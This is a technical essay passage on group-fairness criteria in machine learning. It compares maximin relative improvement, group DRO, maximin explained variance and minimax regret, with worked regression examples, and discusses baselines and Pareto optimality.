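A designer would like to know that ρ* is not tiny before computing it. Under three conditions, m groups can always have at least 1/m of their available improvement each. The loss must be convex, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is no more than the average of the separate losses. The model class must contain every average of its models. And no group's optimal model may leave another group worse off than the baseline. The proof, worked here, takes the average of all m group-optimal models:

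f̄ = (f_1* + f_2* + … + f_m*) / m

By convexity, group g's risk under f̄ is at most the average of its risks under these m models. One of them is its own optimal model, with risk R_g(f_g*). Under each of the other m − 1, its risk is at most R_g(f_0), by the third condition. So

R_g(f̄) ≤ (1/m) R_g(f_g*) + (1 − 1/m) R_g(f_0)

which means that group g's share is at least 1/m. This holds for every group, and f_RI has a smallest share at least as large as that of f̄, so ρ* ≥ 1/m.

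If the designer picked one group at random and adopted its favourite model, each group would have a 1/m chance of its full improvement and, under the third condition, would never lose. The averaged model gives each group at least the expected value of this lottery, without the randomness. In *The midpoint-constrained egalitarian bargaining solution*, Karos and Rachmilevitch (2019) call an outcome that meets this standard "midpoint dominant", meaning that each of n players gets at least one nth of her ideal payoff.

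The bound is often pessimistic. In the one-feature regression with two groups, the third condition holds only when the larger slope is at most twice the smaller. In that case the bound is 50%, but the true figure is at least 89%. With many groups, the bound is very low. For sixty groups, the number that race, sex and age bands produced in the first section, it is less than 2% for each group.

Without the third condition, even that can fail. For slopes of 1 and 0.01, the guaranteed share is about 4%, far below one half. Group A's best line is a hundred times too steep for group B and would raise group B's risk by about 0.98, whereas group B's own best line would lower it by only 0.0001. Any slope above 0.02 makes group B worse off than the baseline, so group A can get at most 4% of its available improvement without harming group B. The solution, θ = 0.0198, is just below the 0.02 limit.

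This outcome is odd because group B also gets only 4%, even though its own best line would not have harmed group A. The designer has made group B's predictions almost twice as steep as they should be to raise group A from about 2% to 4%. This happens because Han and colleagues define a group's greatest possible gain as its gain under its own optimal model, no matter what that model does to others. A common definition in bargaining theory counts only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without an agreement. With that definition, the third condition holds automatically and the 1/m bound holds again. Group A's target becomes the gain it would get from a slope of 0.02, and a slope of about 0.015 then gives each group roughly 75% of its target. Under the original definition, group B's share rises from 4% to 75%, while group A's falls from 3.9% to 3.0%.

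### When the baseline lies outside the model class

The no-harm theorem requires the baseline to be one of the available models. A constant prediction usually meets this condition, because a linear model with an intercept gives a constant prediction when every other coefficient is zero. The condition often fails when the baseline is an existing model that the designer wants to replace.

Han and colleagues note that some groups may then end up with negative shares. They prevent this by requiring at least one model in F to have a lower risk than the baseline for every group. As in the theorem, such a model has a positive share for every group, so the best smallest share, ρ*, is positive too. A model that only matches the baseline for every group is enough to protect against harm, because it makes ρ* at least 0.

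Suppose a lender has been using a separate line for each group and must now switch to a single one. The true slopes are 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, and the old lines had slopes of 0.8 and 0.2, so each was 20% too flat. To do as well as the old lines, the new slope would have to be at least 0.8 for group A and at most 0.3 for group B, so no single line can do both. Maximin relative improvement selects θ = 0.4, which raises each group's relative error from 20% to 60%. The avoidable part of each group's risk is then nine times what it was, so both shares are −800%.

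If the old slopes had been 0.2 for group A and 0.5 for group B, a shared slope of 0.4 would have improved on the old model for both groups. The guarantee would then have held, even though the old model would still have been outside the class.

A designer who can't find a model that matches the baseline for every group can restore the guarantee by adding the old model to the options. The theorem's proof requires nothing else, and the groups' targets stay the same as long as each group could gain from the new class. In the lender's case, ρ* would then be 0 and the lender would keep the two old lines. However, the law may not allow the old model as an option. After the Test-Achats ruling, European insurers could no longer price men and women separately, and if no unisex price matched the old ones for both sexes, every price they could still use made the predictions worse for at least one sex.

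## How do the guarantees change if gains are measured in absolute units?

Maximin relative improvement divides each group's gain by the most that group could have gained. Three older criteria skip the division and compare groups in the raw units of the loss:

- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest risk, R_g(f).
- Maximin explained variance maximises the smallest gain over the baseline, R_g(f_0) − R_g(f).
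- Minimax regret minimises the largest regret, R_g(f) − R_g(f_g*).

Group DRO is another name for the minimax rule. The criteria differ only in whether they measure a group's risk from zero, from the baseline's risk, or from the group's best achievable risk. This choice can produce very different models even with two groups and one feature.

### What the three criteria are for

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues brought group DRO to neural networks in 2019. Training usually minimises a model's average loss, which gives large groups more weight than small ones. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* that the mix of groups can change after training. Group DRO addresses both problems by minimising the largest group risk. A model's risk on any mix of the groups is a weighted average of its group risks, so it can't exceed the largest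 of them. If a hospital's model has a largest group risk of 0.2, its overall risk stays at or below 0.2 however the mix of patients shifts, as long as the groups themselves don't change.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed maximin explained variance in 2015 for linear regression on large datasets pooled from different sources. Their baseline predicts the average outcome, so under squared loss a group's gain is the amount of variance the model explains. The criterion suits statisticians who want effects that hold in every group. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Bühlmann and Guo, 2023) shows that it keeps patterns the groups share and drops those that vary around zero. Suppose schooling raises income by the same amount in two groups, while age raises it in one and lowers it in the other. The chosen model uses schooling and ignores age,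 because any weight on age would reduce one group's gain.

Minimax regret is designed to handle noise. Agarwal and Zhang wanted a model with low regret on every population it might meet, and they showed that minimising the largest risk doesn't provide one. They proved this with the first section's example of a predictable group and a coin-flip group. Group DRO selects the guess of 0.6, which has a largest regret of 0.21, while minimax regret selects 0.3, which has a largest regret of 0.03.

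The result also holds if the designer can choose any constant guess. Group DRO then selects 0.5, the best guess for the coin-flip group alone, which gives the predictable group a regret of 0.16. A guess of 0.3 would give each group a regret of 0.04.

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) develops the criterion for data whose groups are known in advance and applies it to kidney transplant records from hundreds of centres.

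### Four rules, one regression

The regression from the previous section has one feature, a slope of 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, and a baseline that predicts 0 for everyone. Group A's available improvement is 1 and group B's is 0.0625. The designer chooses a single slope, θ.

| Rule | Chosen θ | Group A's regret | Group B's regret | Group A's share | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
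| Maximin explained variance | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 | 44% | 100% |
| Maximin relative improvement | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 64% | 64% |
| Minimax regret | 0.625 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 86% | −125% |
| Group DRO, noise variances 2 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 100% | −800% |
| Group DRO, noise variances 1 and 1 | 0.625 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 86% | −125% |
| Group DRO, noise variances 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 | 44% | 100% |

Under maximin explained variance, group B gets the line the designer would have built for it alone. Group A gains 2θ − θ² over the baseline and group B gains 0.5θ − θ². Group B's gain is smaller at every positive θ, so the designer maximizes it. The same happens with any two positive slopes, so the group with less to gain gets all of its available improvement. With slopes of 1 and 0.01, group A would get 2% of its available improvement, half the share it gets under maximin relative improvement.

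Minimax regret selects the midpoint of the two slopes, so each group loses about 0.14 compared with its best line. That is more than group B could have gained over the baseline, so group B ends up worse off than under the baseline. In this kind of regression, this happens to the group with the smaller slope whenever the larger slope is more than three times the smaller, because the midpoint is then more than double the smaller slope.

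For group DRO, the answer depends on noise that no model can remove. The group risks are (θ − 1)² + σ_A² and (θ − 0.25)² + σ_B², where σ_A² and σ_B² are the noise variances. Setting the two risks equal gives

θ = 0.625 + (σ_A² − σ_B²) / 1.5

If this falls outside the range from 0.25 to 1, the designer uses the nearer endpoint. Group A gets its own best line once its noise variance exceeds group B's by 0.5625, the squared difference between the slopes. Mo and colleagues give the general condition and describe group DRO as degenerating to a single group's model when it holds.

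Suppose the slopes stay the same but someone starts recording group A's outcomes less carefully, which raises its noise variance from 1 to 2, while group B's stays at 1. The group DRO solution moves from 0.625 to 1, and group B's regret quadruples even though nothing about group B has changed. The new model doesn't make up for the poor records in group A either. The other three rules are unaffected, because the noise cancels when the designer subtracts either reference risk. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) note in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that if the model class contains each group's true regression function, minimising the largest regret gives the model that group DRO would give if no group had any noise.

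Maximin explained variance need not be as one-sided as the single-feature example suggests. Suppose instead that income depends only on schooling in group A, with a slope of 1, and only on age in group B, with a slope of 0.5. The two features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the available improvements are 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B.

| Rule | Weight on schooling | Weight on age | Group A's share | Group B's share |
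|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin explained variance | 0.20 | 0.40 | 20% | 80% |
| Maximin relative improvement | 0.33 | 0.33 | 44% | 44% |
| Minimax regret | 0.50 | 0.25 | 69% | −25% |

Now both groups have to give something up. Under maximin explained variance, each gains 0.20 over the baseline. Under minimax regret, each falls 0.31 short of its own best model. That is again more than group B could have gained over the baseline, so group B does worse than the baseline.

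Mo and colleagues describe these solutions geometrically. If the features have the same distribution in every group, each group's best linear model is a point whose coordinates are the model's weights. Maximin explained variance selects the point closest to zero in the region that the groups' points span. Minimax regret selects the centre of the smallest circle (or, with correlated features, ellipse) that encloses the points. So if one group's features predict nothing, its point is at zero, and maximin explained variance selects zero, which leaves the other groups with the baseline.

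### Where the no-harm guarantee comes from

The previous section's proof of the no-harm guarantee still works without the division, so it also covers gains in absolute units. Maximin explained variance therefore leaves no group worse off than an available baseline. The guarantee depends on measuring each group's gain from a model that the designer could have kept.

Minimax regret and group DRO don't offer this protection because their objectives don't include the baseline. Minimax regret could therefore leave white workers in North Dakota worse off than a flat average would.

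Each rule puts some limit on every group's risk. Let G* be the largest possible value of the smallest gain, and r* the smallest possible value of the largest regret. The last two columns give the limits for the one-feature regression with a noise variance of 1 in both groups, where the baseline risks are 2.00 and 1.06.

| Rule | Upper limit on group g's risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
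| Group DRO | γ_1 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Maximin explained variance | R_g(f_0) − G* | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| Minimax regret | R_g(f_g*) + r* | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Maximin relative improvement | (1 − ρ*) R_g(f_0) + ρ* R_g(f_g*) | 1.36 | 1.02 |

The limit under minimax regret rules out harm to a group only if r* is no larger than the group's available improvement. Here r* is 0.14, so the limit protects group A but not group B. The limit under maximin explained variance protects every group, but it guarantees group A only a very small improvement. G* can never exceed the smallest available improvement of any group, so even a group with a lot to gain is guaranteed no more than that. Group A does better than its limit in this case, with a risk of 1.56, because the line that suits group B happens to help group A too.

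A designer who likes minimax regret but wants to rule out harm can add the constraint that no group does worse than the baseline. In the regression, group B is no worse off as long as θ is at most 0.5, so the constrained solution is θ = 0.5. Group A then gets 75% of its available improvement and group B gets 0%, whereas group B gets 64% under maximin relative improvement. The constraint is therefore enough to prevent harm, but guaranteeing each group a share of its available improvement requires dividing its gain by that improvement.

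Because of the division, the choice of model also doesn't depend on the units used to measure each group's losses. Multiplying all of one group's losses by ten multiplies both the numerator and denominator of that group's share by ten, so the share stays the same.

### Relative improvement as rescaled regret

A group's relative improvement is one minus its regret divided by its available improvement, Δ_g. Making the smallest share as large as possible is therefore the same as making the largest value of this ratio as small as possible:

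(R_g(f) − R_g(f_g*)) / Δ_g

Maximin relative improvement is minimax regret with each group's regret divided by its available improvement, Δ_g. It is also maximin explained variance with each group's gain divided by Δ_g. If Δ_g is the same for every group, the division makes no difference and the three rules give the same solution. If the baseline risks are also equal, group DRO gives that solution too.

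In the one-feature regression, dividing group B's regret by 0.0625 multiplies it by 16, while group A's stays the same. So a designer would also choose θ = 0.4 by using minimax regret and counting a unit of error in group B as 16 times as bad as one in group A.

Agarwal and Zhang also propose a version of minimax regret that divides each population's regret by a different number, but for a statistical reason. They have data from a single training population and reweight it to represent the others. Heavier reweighting makes the estimated regret less reliable, so they divide by a measure of how heavy the reweighting is. This keeps one poorly covered population from loosening the guarantee for the rest. The divisor depends on how well the data cover a population, not on how much that population stands to gain.

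### Regret when groups have different information

Konti and colleagues recently studied regret in a setting where patients have had different medical tests, treating everyone with the same combination of tests as a group. Raw risks are especially hard to compare across such groups. If one group has had a blood test and a similar group has had a blood test and a scan, the second group's best achievable loss can't be higher than the first's, provided that its model can ignore the scan. Under group DRO, the patients without a scan may dominate training even when the model already does as well as it can for them.

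Some methods minimise the largest regret, also called excess loss, which is the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loss achievable for that group. They estimate the lowest achievable loss by training models on part of the group's data and testing them on the rest. If the estimate is too high, the group's regret looks too small and the group gets too little weight, so these methods usually lower the estimate by a margin, which is wider for smaller groups.

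Compared with leading methods on medical datasets, their system reduced the largest group loss by up to 79% and the largest excess loss by up to 95%. These are best cases, and they can't be attributed to the change of criterion alone, because the system also has a new way of sharing what it learns between groups with no tests in common. Like the self-employed loan applicants, patients who have had only an uninformative test can have zero regret and still get poor predictions.

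Freni and colleagues adapt random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, so that a designer can train them under any of the three absolute criteria. They also prove that a model's regret on any mix of the training groups is no larger than its largest regret on a single group, which extends the guarantee for mixtures to regret.

### The case for absolute units

A unit of error may matter equally to everyone. If the loss counts missed cancers, one more missed cancer is as bad in group B as in group A. It is then hard to justify counting sixteen missed cancers in group A as no worse than one in group B because the model could never have helped group B much. With equal-sized groups, moving from θ = 0.4 to θ = 0.625 reduces total error, since it lowers group A's risk by 0.22 and raises group B's by 0.12, but group B can still object that it is worse off than under the baseline.

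Ignoring units also has a drawback, because a designer who knows how harmful each group's errors are can't account for this under the relative improvement rule without changing it. Suppose a missed diagnosis does twice as much damage in group B, so the hospital doubles all of that group's losses. In the regression, the minimax regret solution moves from 0.625 to about 0.56, closer to what group B needs. The relative improvement solution stays at 0.4, because the doubling cancels out of group B's share.

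This argument depends on how well the loss function measures the harm of an error. Han and colleagues predict the logarithm of income, so an error of 0.1 is roughly a tenth of a person's pay, or about $2,000 for someone who earns $20,000 and $10,000 for someone who earns $100,000. Whether those errors are equally bad depends on what the predictions are for. If nobody can tell, comparing shares at least avoids assuming that they are. Han and colleagues don't claim that their rule is best in every setting, but they recommend it particularly when groups differ a lot in how predictable they are.

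A proportional rule can also leave the highest-risk group with more risk than necessary. In the regression with equal noise, group A has a risk of 1.36 under maximin relative improvement, although the designer could lower it to 1.14 without raising group B's above 1.14. If a model is too inaccurate to use for any group whose risk is above 1.2, group DRO gives both groups a usable model, while maximin relative improvement does so only for group B.

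Agarwal and Zhang themselves construct a case in which group DRO arguably makes the better choice. The designer has three models, with these risks (their example allows any small gap where the table has 0.01):

| Model | Group A's risk | Group B's risk |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Group A's best achievable risk is 0 and group B's is 0.40. The largest regret is 0.60 under X, 0.50 under Y and 0.51 under Z, so minimax regret selects Y. Compared with Z, Y lowers group A's risk by 0.01 and raises group B's by 0.50. Group DRO selects Z. Group A's regret is large under Y and Z only because X is perfect for group A, even though X is useless to group B.

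Relative improvement doesn't reliably avoid this mistake. If the baseline risks are 0.60 for group A and 1 for group B, and both groups have an available improvement of 0.60, the proportional rule agrees with minimax regret. Model Y gives each group about 17% of its available improvement, while Model Z gives group A 15% and group B 100%. The designer has to reject Model Z because group A's share is about two percentage points lower than under Model Y.

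## Which reference points should the guarantee be measured from?

A group's relative improvement depends on its risk under the baseline, its best achievable risk and who counts as a member. The designer chooses all three, and each choice can affect both which model is selected and how large the guarantee is.

### A constant, a deployed model or a pooled model

Han and colleagues recommend a baseline that ignores the features. For a quantity such as income, it predicts the average outcome for everyone, and for a yes-or-no outcome, the overall rate. The available improvement then measures how much the features can improve predictions for a group. They also accept as a baseline a deployed model that uses fewer features than the new one, in which case the available improvement measures what the extra features add.

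In bargaining theory, the baseline corresponds to the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail. Han and colleagues therefore want the designer to fix the baseline in advance, and they advise against using a pooled model, which is trained to minimize average loss on everyone's data. A pooled model is already a compromise between the groups, so the gap between its risk and a group's best risk no longer shows how informative the features are. A group that benefits from this compromise also has no reason to negotiate a different one.

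The second objection can be made precise. With full knowledge of the risks, the pooled model minimizes the average of the group risks, weighted by group size. Lowering one group's risk without raising another's would reduce that average further, so no model can do it, and the pooled model is Pareto optimal. If it is the baseline, ρ* is 0 and maximin relative improvement leaves every group's risk unchanged, which still satisfies the no-harm guarantee. Han and colleagues say in an appendix that when the baseline belongs to the class, some model must improve on it for every group, but a pooled baseline is a counterexample.

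A constant prediction isn't entirely neutral either, because the overall average depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose 90% of workers belong to a group whose outcomes average 0, and 10% to a group whose outcomes average 1. The overall average is 0.1, which is 0.1 above the majority's average and 0.9 below the minority's. Under squared loss, this difference adds 0.01 to the majority's available improvement and 0.81 to the minority's, provided each group's own best model gets its average right. If both groups receive the same share of their available improvement, their regrets are proportional to those improvements. The minority can therefore end up with much more regret just because its average is far from everyone else's.

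A deployed model that has performed badly for one group has the same effect. The group has a lot of room to improve, so an equal share of the available improvement leaves it with a lot of regret. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, treats the corresponding property as a requirement of fairness: a party with a better fallback should get more from the agreement. That is reasonable for two firms that could each walk away, but harder to defend for patients whose fallback is poor because the hospital's last model performed badly for them.

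### How a worse baseline makes the promise cheaper

The regression from the earlier sections has slopes of 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The table changes only the baseline's slope.

| Baseline slope | Chosen θ | Guaranteed share | Group A's regret | Group B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.61 | 99.9% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| −1 | 0.54 | 95% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0 (flat average) | 0.40 | 64% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
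| 0.2 | 0.29 | 22% | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| 0.625 (pooled, equal-sized groups) | 0.625 | 0% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A designer who started from the absurd slope of −10 could report that no group was harmed and that each received 99.9% of its available improvement, but group B's regret would be 0.13, about twice the 0.06 it would have under a flat average. Starting from the pooled baseline gives nearly the same line, but with a guaranteed share of zero. So a guaranteed share means little without its baseline, and shares measured from different baselines are not comparable.

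As the baseline gets worse, the chosen line approaches 0.625, the minimax regret solution, because both available improvements become so large that their ratio approaches one and dividing by them makes less and less difference. The protection relative improvement offers group B therefore depends on a sensible baseline.

A designer who fixes the baseline in advance can't choose it later to make the result look better, but can still choose a bad one. A simple check is to also publish each group's risk under the flat average.

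Diskin and Felsenthal (2007), in *Individual rationality and bargaining*, propose a reference point that is harder to manipulate. They would count only what each party gains beyond the least it could get under any Pareto optimal agreement, or beyond what it could secure alone if that is more. They designed this for a different bargaining rule, but a designer could use it with shares too. In the regression, the Pareto optimal slopes run from 0.25 to 1, and each group's worst slope in that range gives it a regret of 0.56. Measuring from there instead of from the baseline of −10 would lower the guaranteed share from 99.9% to 75%. Group B would still do worse than under the flat average.

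Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, complain that research often uses weak baselines, comparing a new fairness method with a poorly tuned pooled model. They train many versions of the pooled model, find the best accuracy that any version achieved for each group, and keep the version whose group accuracies come closest to those values. A new method counts as fairness without harm only if it improves on that model for both groups.

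A firm that promises only to do no worse than its existing model benefits if that model is poor. Under American disparate impact law, a poor existing model works against the firm. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that a plaintiff can point to an alternative that serves the firm's goals as well as the existing model but has a smaller gap between groups' selection rates. The worse the existing model is, the easier it is to match. The CFPB dropped disparate impact from Regulation B in 2026.

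### Why "fairness without harm" starts from the pooled model

The pooled model that Han and colleagues reject is the usual reference in research on "fairness without harm". Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, give groups their own classifiers and set two conditions. "Rationality" requires each group's classifier to be at least as accurate for that group as a pooled classifier that ignores group membership. "Envy-freeness" requires it to be at least as accurate for that group as any other group's classifier.

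They illustrate the case for separate classifiers with two groups whose outcomes follow opposite patterns. The data contain slightly more people from group A, so the pooled classifier is the best one for group A and the worst one for group B. By their figures, it is wrong for about 33% of group A and 67% of group B. Requiring equal accuracy gives both groups a 50% error rate, while separate classifiers give both 33%.

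If the designer must use one model for everybody, the pooled baseline is a poor standard in this example. Group B could remain at 67% error, worse than a coin flip, and the designer could still truthfully say that nobody had been harmed. The same baseline makes more sense with separate classifiers, because both groups can match or beat it. It may also be what people would get otherwise. Ustun and colleagues imagine letting people withhold their group and receive the pooled classifier instead. Rationality means that a group gains nothing by withholding it.

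The two positions are therefore less opposed than they seem. A pooled model is a useful baseline when it is what would otherwise be used and the new system can do something the pooled model can't, such as take group membership into account. When the designer can only choose another model from the same class, no choice improves on the pooled model for every group.

Avoiding harm doesn't ensure that any group gains, even with separate models. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) train specialised models for demographic groups on medical images, then choose between the specialised and the pooled model for each group. They point out that choosing the pooled model for everyone always satisfies the no-harm condition, so they have to pursue improvement as a separate objective.

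In *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) proposed judging a classifier by what each group would prefer, an idea that Ustun and colleagues built on. Under "preferred treatment", no group would receive favourable decisions more often from another group's classifier. A single shared model always meets this condition, because every group has the same classifier. Under "preferred impact", every group receives at least as many favourable decisions as it would from a classifier that gives all groups favourable decisions at the same rate.

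Zafar and colleagues treat this equal-rate classifier as the disagreement point in a bargaining problem. This is a natural choice if the law or public opinion would otherwise require equal rates. But a classifier that rejects every loan application also has equal rates, and any other classifier offers preferred impact over it. Their main measure of benefit also differs from risk, because a group that receives more loans counts as better off even if the extra borrowers can't repay. Zafar and colleagues do note that a designer could count only favourable decisions for people who merit them.

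### How much could each group have gained?

The second reference point is the most that a group could have gained, which bargaining theorists call its ideal payoff. Han and colleagues allow the model that sets this target to harm other groups. In setting out the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, however, Rachmilevitch counts only outcomes that leave no party below its disagreement payoff. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* supports such a restriction because outcomes that nobody could reach by voluntary agreement should not affect the bargain.

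The difference matters whenever one group's best model harms another. In the regression with a flat baseline, group A's best slope is 1, but any slope above 0.5 makes group B worse off than the baseline. With the restriction, group A's target is therefore what it gains at θ = 0.5, which is 2(0.5) − 0.5² = 0.75, down from 1. Group B's target stays at 0.0625, because its best line also helps group A. Setting the two shares equal gives

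(2θ − θ²) / 0.75 = (0.5θ − θ²) / 0.0625

and the solution is θ = 4/11, or about 0.36. Each group receives about 79% of its restricted target.

| Target for each group | Chosen θ | Group A's gain, as a share of its best in the class | Group B's gain, as a share of its best in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in the class | 0.40 | 64% | 64% |
| Best model that harms nobody | 0.36 | 60% | 79% |

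The restricted target leaves group A about 4 percentage points worse off and group B 15 points better off. The headline figure is higher, at 79%, partly because group A's target was lowered.

The restricted target is better for choosing the model, because group A could never have had a slope of 1 without breaking the promise to group B, so that slope seems a poor reason to strengthen group A's claim. The restricted target is worse for describing the result, because it makes each group's target depend on what the promises to the other groups allow. When the slopes were 1 and 0.01, each group received about 75% of its restricted target, but group A received only 3% of what its own best line would have given it. A designer who uses the restricted target should report both figures.

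The restriction also shows a gap in Han and colleagues' argument for three or more groups. They derive their rule's properties from a bargaining theorem about a modified set of risk vectors, in which no group's risk is above its baseline. If one group's best model raises another group's risk above its baseline, that model's risk vector isn't in the set, so the first group's best risk within the set is the restricted one. But their definition of relative improvement uses the unrestricted best risk, so the theorem applies to their rule only when the two best risks are equal.

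The restricted target doesn't work with a pooled baseline, because no group can gain without harming another. Every target is therefore zero, and no share is defined.

Once the baseline and the targets are settled, it makes no difference whether a designer counts the shares groups receive or the shares they give up. By contrast, Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, notes that the axioms of John Nash's bargaining theory lead to different agreements depending on whether the parties count gains relative to no agreement or sacrifices relative to an ideal.

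### Groups with almost nothing to gain

Han and colleagues exclude groups with no available improvement, whose shares would be undefined. A group with only a tiny available improvement has a defined share, but that group can determine the outcome for everyone. Available improvements differed widely in one state in Han and colleagues' census data, where one racial group's was about a twenty-fifth of the other's when the only feature was whether a worker was the householder.

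Suppose a group C joins groups A and B in the regression. Its slope is 0.01, so its available improvement is 0.0001. As in the earlier example with this slope, group A's share falls to 4%. Leaving group C out would restore θ = 0.4 but raise group C's risk by 0.15. Group C therefore has a serious objection to being left out, even though its available improvement is tiny.

Suppose we replace group C with a group D whose members hardly differ on the feature. The feature's variance in group D is 0.0001, instead of 1, and the slope is −1. The available improvement is again 0.0001. Any positive slope harms group D, so ρ* is 0 and the designer has to keep the baseline. But at θ = 0.4, group D's risk would rise by only about 0.0001. It seems unreasonable to give up all of group A's and group B's improvement to prevent that.

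The available improvement alone cannot distinguish these cases. One remedy is to choose a small amount of risk, δ, and divide each group's regret by its available improvement or δ, whichever is larger. The group's adjusted share is one minus this ratio. No adjusted share is negative under the baseline, so by the same reasoning as for the no-harm guarantee, none is negative under the chosen model. Each group's regret is therefore at most the larger of δ and its available improvement, and its risk exceeds its baseline risk by at most δ.

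With δ = 0.01, group D no longer affects the choice, and the designer can use θ = 0.4. If group C is present instead, the solution is θ = 0.1, which gives group A a share of 19% and raises group C's risk by 0.008. The adjustment also defines a share for a group with no available improvement. However, the designer can promise only that no group will be harmed by more than δ, and has to justify the size of δ to the groups that might bear that harm.

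### How splitting and merging groups changes the promise

Suppose group B, whose slope is 0.25, consists of two halves. The slope is 0.75 in one half and −0.25 in the other, and the feature has the same distribution in both. If the designer treats group B as one group, θ is still 0.4 and the guaranteed share remains 64%.

| Group | Gain over the baseline at θ = 0.4 | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
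| Group B as a whole | 0.04 | 64% |
| Half with slope 0.75 | 0.44 | 78% |
| Half with slope −0.25 | −0.36 | −576% |

Half of group B is much worse off than under the baseline, even though the group as a whole receives the promised share. If the designer treats the halves as separate groups, no line helps every group, and ρ* falls to zero.

A guarantee that holds for every subgroup also holds for the larger group they form. Suppose that every subgroup receives at least a share ρ ≥ 0 of its available improvement. The larger group's gain is the weighted average of the subgroups' gains, so it is at least ρ times the weighted average of their available improvements. The larger group's available improvement cannot exceed that average, because its best model has to serve all the subgroups at once. So the larger group also receives at least a share ρ of its available improvement, provided that it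 has some.

As long as the baseline is in the class, merging groups can therefore raise the guaranteed share but never lower it, so a designer who wants an impressive figure has a reason to define groups broadly. Splitting a group into halves with the same pattern doesn't change the guaranteed share, because the smallest share doesn't depend on the number or size of the groups that receive it.

Ustun and colleagues deal with this by applying their guarantees to the smallest groups that the recorded attributes define. In one example, young men and old men have separate classifiers, while all women share one. Young women and old women must still each do at least as well as under the pooled classifier. A very small group may have too few members in the data to check the guarantee, so they allow a weaker version that covers only the groups with their own classifiers.

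*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) lets an algorithm find the groups. It divides people by their features, without knowing their race or sex, and trains a classifier for each group. These groups can follow real differences in the data more closely than demographic categories do, and the method can be used where privacy rules prevent the designer from collecting those categories. But the guarantee covers only the groups the algorithm found. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, the error rate can fall by five percentage points because the men's falls by fifteen and the women's rises by five. If this happens in every group, women as a whole are worse off than under the pooled model, even though every group covered by the guarantee has gained.

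## Is the resulting risk vector Pareto optimal?

A model can give every group the guaranteed share and still waste improvement that some group could have had at nobody's expense. Suppose two models give three groups these shares of their available improvement, and no model has a smallest share above 40%:

| Model | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 90% |

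Maximin relative improvement ranks the two models equally, because the smallest share is 40% in both. A search for a maximin model could therefore return the first one, which is not Pareto optimal because switching to the second would help group C without hurting the others.

The resulting risk vector is weakly Pareto optimal, as it is for every maximin model. If another model raised every group's share, it would also raise the smallest share, and the original model would not have been a maximin model. Every minimax model is also weakly Pareto optimal, by the same argument.

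### Why a leximin model is always Pareto optimal

Leximin breaks the tie in favour of the second model because it then compares the second-smallest shares, and after those the third-smallest. To show that leximin on risks always gives a Pareto optimal risk vector, let f be a leximin model for risks, and suppose that another model, f′, lowers at least one group's risk and raises no group's.

1. Sort each model's risks from largest to smallest. Lowering some numbers in a list and raising none can't increase its largest entry, its second-largest or any other. So each entry in the sorted list for f′ is at most the matching entry for f.
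2. The risks under f′ have a smaller sum, so the two sorted lists must differ somewhere.
3. At the first difference, f′ has the lower entry. Leximin therefore ranks f′ above f, which contradicts the assumption that f is a leximin model.

The proof also works for relative improvements. Each group's available improvement is positive, so a lower risk always means a larger share of that improvement, and the same steps apply with the shares sorted from smallest to largest. The proof doesn't depend on the loss function or the shape of the model class, but it assumes that a leximin model exists and that the designer knows the true risks.

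Other tie-breaking rules can also ensure Pareto optimality. Diana and colleagues choose the minimax model with the lowest overall error. If everyone belongs to exactly one group, this model is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would also be minimax and have a lower overall error. So Pareto optimality is a reason to break ties, but the reason to use leximin has to be concern for the next worst-off group.

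### Minimax Pareto fairness

Martinez and colleagues apply the minimax rule only to Pareto optimal classifiers and call the result "minimax Pareto fair". They describe Pareto optimal classifiers as doing "no unnecessary harm", meaning that a group bears extra risk only when this reduces the risk of some other group. This differs from the no-harm guarantee because a group can suffer "necessary" harm and end up far worse off than under the baseline.

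If a Pareto optimal classifier gives every group the same risk, it is also minimax Pareto fair. A classifier with a lower maximum risk would lower every group's risk, which Pareto optimality rules out.

Martinez and colleagues also compare their rule with choosing the Pareto optimal classifier that has the smallest gap in risk between groups. With two groups, the two rules agree, at least when the Pareto optimal risk vectors form an unbroken curve. With three groups, they can disagree. Suppose the only options have risks (0.10, 0.30, 0.25) and (0.20, 0.32, 0.21). Both are Pareto optimal, because the first two groups have lower risk under the first option and the third group has lower risk under the second. A designer who minimises the gap would choose the second option, since its gap is 0.12 instead of 0.20, but that choice raises the lowest risk from 0.10 to 0.20 and the worst-off group's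 risk from 0.30 to 0.32.

### What averaging two models achieves

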